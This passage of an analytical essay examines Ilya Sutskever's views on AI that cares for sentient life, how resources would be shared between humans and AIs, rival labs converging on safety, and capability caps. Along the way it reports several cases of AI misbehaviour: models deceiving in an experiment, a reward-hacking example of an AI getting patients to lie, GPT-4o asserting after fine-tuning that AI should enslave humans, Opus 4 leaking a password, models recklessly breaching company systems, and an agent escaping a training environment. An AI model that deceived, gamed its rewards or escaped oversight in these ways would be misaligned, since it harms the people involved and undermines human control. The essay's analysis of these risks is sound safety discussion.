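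Sutskever expects minds to reuse the self-model because doing so is efficient. But before the training, whatever reuse had arisen by itself in these models didn't prevent deception, and the two larger models deceived Bob every time. The prompt told the models to want the object, and three models from different makers are not enough to establish a trend. Still, the experiment is better evidence that engineers can add useful overlap than that it arises automatically with intelligence.

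### Humans as a tiny minority

Patel's objection would hold even if all of this worked. He said at 01:02:06 that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions and later quadrillions of them, so care for sentient life is a strange choice if the goal is some kind of human control over the future.

Suppose there are 8 billion people and A AIs, and a superintelligence gives every sentient being the same amount. People then receive 8 billion / (8 billion + A) of everything, which is 0.8% with a trillion AIs. Other rules give very different results:

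| Rule | Human share with 1 trillion AIs | Human share with 1 quadrillion AIs |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount for every being | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| The same, but each human counts as 100 AIs | 44% | 0.08% |
| Maximum total wellbeing, if AIs turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently | 0% | 0% |
| A fixed 0.01% for humans | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Giving people extra weight only delays the result, since enough AIs would outweigh any fixed multiple. The two bottom rows come from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, people ought to hand everything to minds that benefit more and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. They prefer a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources. They think ordinary people might find this at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital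 minds would make the world so much richer. Total resources would have to grow 10,000-fold for that share to equal all that humanity has now.

Treating humans and digital minds equally causes problems even without a utilitarian in charge. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income open to digital minds that copy themselves quickly. If everyone gets the same payment, it soon falls below what a human needs to live. If the state instead spends money where it buys the most, it may choose a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human. Voting has the same problem, because the AIs would be an enormous majority. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that this mixes two worries: that one AI might benefit far more from resources than any person, and that AIs might far outnumber people. Limits on copying would help only with the second.

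Some kinds of care avoid these results. An AI could respect what people already own and help others only with the rest. Or it could hold that morality is about making existing beings happy and gives no reason to create new happy ones. That view would remove the reason to fill the world with AIs, but it gives people no priority over AIs that already exist. In its strict form, it implies that we owe future generations no action on climate change.

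AI Frontiers recommends "Eigenism", under which each individual weights others' wellbeing by how closely connected they are, as parents do with their children. This protects people as long as people do the weighting, but a superintelligence following the same rule could reasonably conclude that its closest connections were to its own copies. Shulman and Bostrom also note that people may have closer social ties to the AIs they work with than to strangers on the other side of the world.

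The essay's better objection to the 0.01% compromise is that nobody controls the outcome so precisely. If an AI that maximizes wellbeing has to choose between human survival and vast numbers of happy AIs, it will choose the AIs. A guarantee for people therefore has to be a limit on what the AI may do, because the AI could withdraw a mere concession once keeping it meant losing too much wellbeing elsewhere. Sutskever could accept such a limit, and I see no other way to answer Patel. But the limit would bring back special concern for humans, and Sutskever's case for caring about all sentient life was that such concern is harder to instil.

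### Care without single-mindedness

Sutskever himself worried that if a sufficiently powerful system cares for sentient life "in a very single-minded way", "we might not like the results" (01:04:10). He thought capping the power of such systems would help, but he wasn't sure how to do it. He suggested that perhaps nobody should build "an RL agent in the usual sense", meaning a system that pursues one reward without limit. People are only "semi-RL agents", he said, because their emotions make them tire of one reward and turn to another. He also pointed to the market, which he called short-sighted, and to the American government, whose three branches were designed to fight each other forever.

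Tiring might matter because it could stop an AI from giving everything to other AIs. Suppose an AI divides one unit of resources, giving h to humans and a to AIs, and AIs get k times as much wellbeing from each unit. If it maximizes h + ka, it gives the AIs everything whenever k is greater than 1. If its interest in each group fades as that group does better, so that it maximizes log h + log ka, it gives each group half, however large k is. The even split depends on treating humanity as one group. If the AI's interest fades separately for each individual, it gives every being the same amount, and people again get 0.8%.

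So the suggestion has some merit, but it lets the designers choose the groups. It also makes the system less reliable. People tire of caring for others too, and we probably don't want a superintelligence that loses interest in us.

### Unreliable generalization and the puzzle of social desires

Whichever of these aims developers choose, they still have to train the AI to pursue it. Sutskever said that an AI's ability to learn human values is fragile, and so is its ability to optimize them. He asked whether both problems are instances of unreliable generalization, which he thinks also holds back today's models (01:04:10).

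If trainers reward an AI when the patients it helps report feeling better, it may learn to produce good reports. This would look the same as care until the AI met a patient it could persuade to lie. Or it may learn roughly the right idea of wellbeing, but search so hard for ways to increase it that it ends up in situations unlike its training, where that idea is wrong. An AI that generalized as people do might avoid both mistakes.

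This is a useful way to see the problem, but better generalization is unlikely to be the whole answer. An AI can understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else. It can also apply a lesson too broadly. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to assert that AI should enslave humans. Makers need to control which lesson an AI draws from its training. Sutskever said that the question of what much better generalization would do is "still unanswerable".

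Evolution gives Sutskever some hope that control is possible. He finds it easy to see how genes could make us like the smell of food, since they can wire a smell sensor to the brain's dopamine neurons. But people also care very reliably about their social standing, which no sensor detects. The brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. Evolution seems to have instilled this desire quickly, and he knows of no good explanation of how.

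Sutskever considered and rejected the idea that the genome marks a fixed location in the brain and makes us care about whatever fires there. Some children who lose half their brain in surgery still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half, so the locations can't be fixed. Another possibility is that genes make simple cues rewarding, such as smiles and a warm voice, and the child's brain learns what produces them. If so, engineers might copy the method, though the result would depend a good deal on upbringing.

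The puzzle is good, but social standing is an awkward example for an argument about care. You can want people to think well of you without caring how they fare, and an AI with only that desire would flatter them.

### The first systems, and afterwards

Sutskever expects several very powerful AIs to appear at roughly the same time. If the "first N" of them care for humanity or for sentient life, he thinks things could go well, "at least for quite some time" (01:07:58). He didn't say how large N is or why the first ones matter most. Presumably they could restrain any that came later.

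The condition is hard to meet. If five such systems each have an independent 90% chance of turning out right, the chance that all five do is only 59%. If the companies all use the same method, the chance is closer to 90%, but a flaw in that method would probably affect all five.

Sutskever doesn't rely on AI caring about sentient life as a long-run solution. He said universal high income might keep everyone comfortable for a while, but political arrangements don't last. He saw a different problem with giving each person an AI that does their bidding. The AI would earn money, argue for its owner's interests in politics and send a short report, and the owner would say "Great, keep it up" and no longer take part in any of it.

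Sutskever's answer, which he twice said he doesn't like, is for people to become part AI through "Neuralink++", a far more advanced version of the brain implants made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. The person would then receive the AI's understanding "wholesale" and be fully involved in any situation the AI was in.

That would keep people informed but not necessarily in charge. If the artificial part thinks faster and knows more, the human part may understand every decision without making any. People who refused the implant would be in the same position as the man with the short report. Sutskever's dislike of the idea seems well founded, but he offered no other way for people to remain participants.

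## Will rival labs converge on the same safety strategy?

Sutskever's hopes for the first few superintelligences depend on several companies making good choices at about the same time, and he thinks they will. In an answer starting at 00:56:10, he told Patel that fierce competitors will begin to collaborate on safety, that governments and the public will want "to do something", and that AI companies will become "much more paranoid" once AI feels powerful. At 01:20:49 he also predicted a "convergence of strategies", in which companies realize that they need some way to talk to each other and that their first real superintelligence should be aligned and "care for sentient life, care for people, democratic, one of those, some combination thereof".

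He attributes all four to a change in how people will behave once they can see AI's power. That is also why he wants the public to see it early. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recalls how hard it was to persuade most policymakers and companies to drop a hands-off approach while AI still looked like an ordinary technology.

When Patel asked why all the companies would converge, Sutskever said he mainly meant their alignment strategies (01:23:32). He thinks their technical approaches will probably converge too, but either can happen without the other. SSI says it has a different technical approach but an aim that everyone should share. The larger labs are closer to the opposite, with similar models but different published accounts of what those models should value. Sutskever thinks the models are so alike because companies pre-train them on the same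 data.

### The joint evaluation of 2025

Sutskever's example of rivals cooperating was "a first small step," as he called it, by OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. In its tests, OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer.

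| OpenAI's test | What it checks | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model puts its developer's rules above a user's requests | As well as OpenAI's best models, or slightly better |
| Jailbreaking | Whether users can trick a model out of its safeguards | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Whether a model makes things up | Refused up to 70% of questions, with low accuracy on the rest |
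| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people or pursues hidden aims | Sonnet 4 did best, along with o3; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* that both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse.

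The comparisons are rough. For one of the instruction tests, people found the trick prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, so the prompts targeted those models' weak points and not Claude's. Individual failures were probably more useful than the rankings. In one case, Opus 4 recognized an attempt to steal a password and reasoned that it shouldn't reveal it, but then did so anyway.

These evaluations are weak evidence that the rivals' relationship has changed. OpenAI and Anthropic tested models that were already public, and neither gained any say over the other's releases. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

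### "Much more paranoid"

Sutskever thought AI didn't feel powerful because it made mistakes. But in the summer of 2026, mistakes made its power obvious when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the systems of real companies during security tests. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A weaker model could have misjudged its surroundings in the same way without doing any harm.

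Some companies reacted by slowing their own work. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). That month Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the past few months had convinced him that labs must slow the growth of AI's capabilities. In November he revealed that Anthropic had delayed training, according to Lotz in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

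Sutskever's prediction has therefore come true for at least two leading companies. The pause and the delay are better evidence of real worry than the essays are, because a leader that slows down alone loses ground. A leader does benefit if everyone slows down, so a sceptic could see calls for a slowdown as self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

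The same companies kept improving their models. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's own figures show a huge leap in pre-training from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to its next internal model. Sutskever's account leaves out that visibly powerful AI is also tempting. A demonstration that frightens a lab may convince its investors and rivals that they have more to gain than they thought. OpenAI argues that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, which implies that competition can reward the least cautious.

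### Talking to each other

Rivals began to talk more in late 2026, mostly in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pre-training results, although they show competitors where it stands. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed shared limits on superintelligence. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own results, an offer to collaborate and several objections. Labs rarely share such data, so this exchange goes well beyond the 2025 evaluation, but it had not produced an agreement by early December.

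Antitrust law may be one reason for caution. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Sutskever said companies would find "some way" to talk to each other but didn't mention antitrust law.

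Governments have acted too, though the main federal step requires little of the companies. On 29 September six American companies signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have until 31 December to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported, but minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until a month later, on 31 January 2027. Rivals can easily converge on rules this weak. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, and Amodei (2026),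 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation.

The states have gone further. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with New York's law taking effect on 1 January 2027. But both legislatures passed their bills before Sutskever spoke, so neither law is much of a test of his prediction. Illinois is a better test because it acted later. In July 2026 it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

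Public opinion fits the prediction. More Americans are concerned than excited about AI, and there is broad support for more regulation. It is less clear that AI's visible power is the cause. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates in the midterm elections campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. People can want action on these issues without having felt AI's power in Sutskever's sense.

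### Do they want the same superintelligence?

Companies can follow the same procedures, such as audits and shared measurements, while building AIs with very different aims. What they have published about those aims doesn't match Sutskever's list very well.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it wants systems that are "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control", and wants power spread widely.

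Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 also tells Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement, but for a different reason. It presents this as a rule for the current period, because training may have given a model bad values that nobody has noticed. It also asks Claude to care about the people it affects and to weigh the interests of any non-human beings that matter morally. This is the closest of the three to care for sentient life, though such care is one consideration among many.

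All three companies therefore want people to be able to control AI, at least for now, but Sutskever's list doesn't include human control. An AI could obey people without caring about anyone, and one that does care might have good reasons to disobey. He did say the first superintelligence should be "aligned", which could include human control, but a meaning that broad would also include almost anything else a company might want. Anthropic and Microsoft openly disagree about whether an AI's own interests count.

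The item "democratic" fits OpenAI best, but Sutskever's shared history with the company makes this weak evidence of convergence. He, Altman and Brockman wrote in an earlier statement that the public should democratically set the limits and goals of superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Labs that agree on this principle may still disagree about who decides. When Altman said in August 2026 that people should "deeply control the future", commentators took it as a dig at Amodei, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

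The prediction is also vague enough that most outcomes would fit it. It has no date, and Sutskever said companies might realize "if not already" that they share an aim. One company could build an AI that cares only about people, and another could build one that cares equally about every sentient being. Both would fit his phrase "one of those", yet the two AIs could pursue very different futures once AIs outnumber people. A stricter test would be to ask each company the same question, such as whether its AI should ever favour a large number of AIs over a smaller number of people, and compare the answers.

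### Capping the most powerful systems

Sutskever thinks it would be "really materially helpful" to cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, but he wasn't sure how (01:02:37). He later said it would be nice if there were "some kind of agreement or something", though he didn't predict one. His reason was the danger of a very powerful, single-minded system. OpenAI similarly argues that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as Faisal quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

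OpenAI proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Labs could loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but they would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Pachocki's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Suppose a text has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came at position i. Then:

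loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

The number is hard to compare between labs because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, with a total loss of 500. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Labs could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would still have to agree on the test text and keep it out of their training data.

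A bigger problem is that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. A cap at GPT-4's level would have done little to stop that progress. Using models with downloadable weights, Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that capabilities at a fixed perplexity grow 52% as fast as they do at the frontier (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading labs, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and perhaps slow it less, because labs would move their effort to whatever the cap left out.

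Kaplan makes a related objection, that limits on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. This should worry Sutskever in particular, since he suggested that it might be safest not to build "an RL agent in the usual sense". Perplexity would also be a poor measure of the system he has in mind, a superintelligent 15-year-old that would learn mostly on the job. It could stay under a limit on text prediction and still overtake every expert after release.

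Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI. That is closer to Sutskever's picture of extreme power, a computing cluster the size of a continent. But companies would have an incentive to relabel their work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds AI up. A limit on computing power would also do less to restrain a learner that needed very little of it. Any limit on ability would depend on good tests, but Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

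As Constantin points out, OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description until someone outside the labs can stop a lab from proceeding, but it is too harsh on the principle, since a rule that stops a lab until it can show adequate safeguards could be very restrictive.

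Sutskever also mentioned at 01:25:13 that superintelligent AIs could be narrow and still useful. Many narrow systems would probably be easier to contain than one that can do everything. But a human-like learner stays narrow only until someone teaches it another job, so its makers would have to restrict what it is allowed to learn as well as what it can do at first.

### If one company gets there first

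Whether rival labs agree on a safety strategy matters only if several labs stay competitive. Patel asked at 01:24:49 why the company that first gets a continually learning AI wouldn't keep all the gains. Sutskever answered that in the past, when one company made an advance, others scrambled to produce something similar and prices fell. He then predicted that companies would specialize. One company's AI might become very good at litigation and another's at some other complicated work. Each company would have put so much computing and experience into its field that a competitor wouldn't want to start learning it from scratch.

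Patel objected that a human-like learner can learn anything, so the first company to have one could assign a copy to every job in the economy. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" (01:28:19) but said he had a strong intuition that this would not happen.

Limited computing is a better argument for specialization than Sutskever's intuition. Suppose the leader earns $10 from an hour of computing in litigation and $4 in accounting, while a rival earns $3 in accounting. As long as the leader has more litigation than it can handle, it loses $6 for every hour it spends on accounting, so it leaves accounting to the rival even though it would earn more there than the rival does. But this protects the rival only while the leader is short of computing, and the leader's profits would help it buy more.

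Starting later also hurts the rival. If a copy needs six months to learn a job and the leader is a year ahead, the leader's copies could have learned every job before the rival's first copy starts. Good generalization would put the rival further behind, because what one copy learned in litigation would help other copies in accounting, and a generalist would narrow the specialists' lead. The history Sutskever cites is weaker evidence than it looks, because past AIs did not learn on the job and using them did not extend their makers' head starts.
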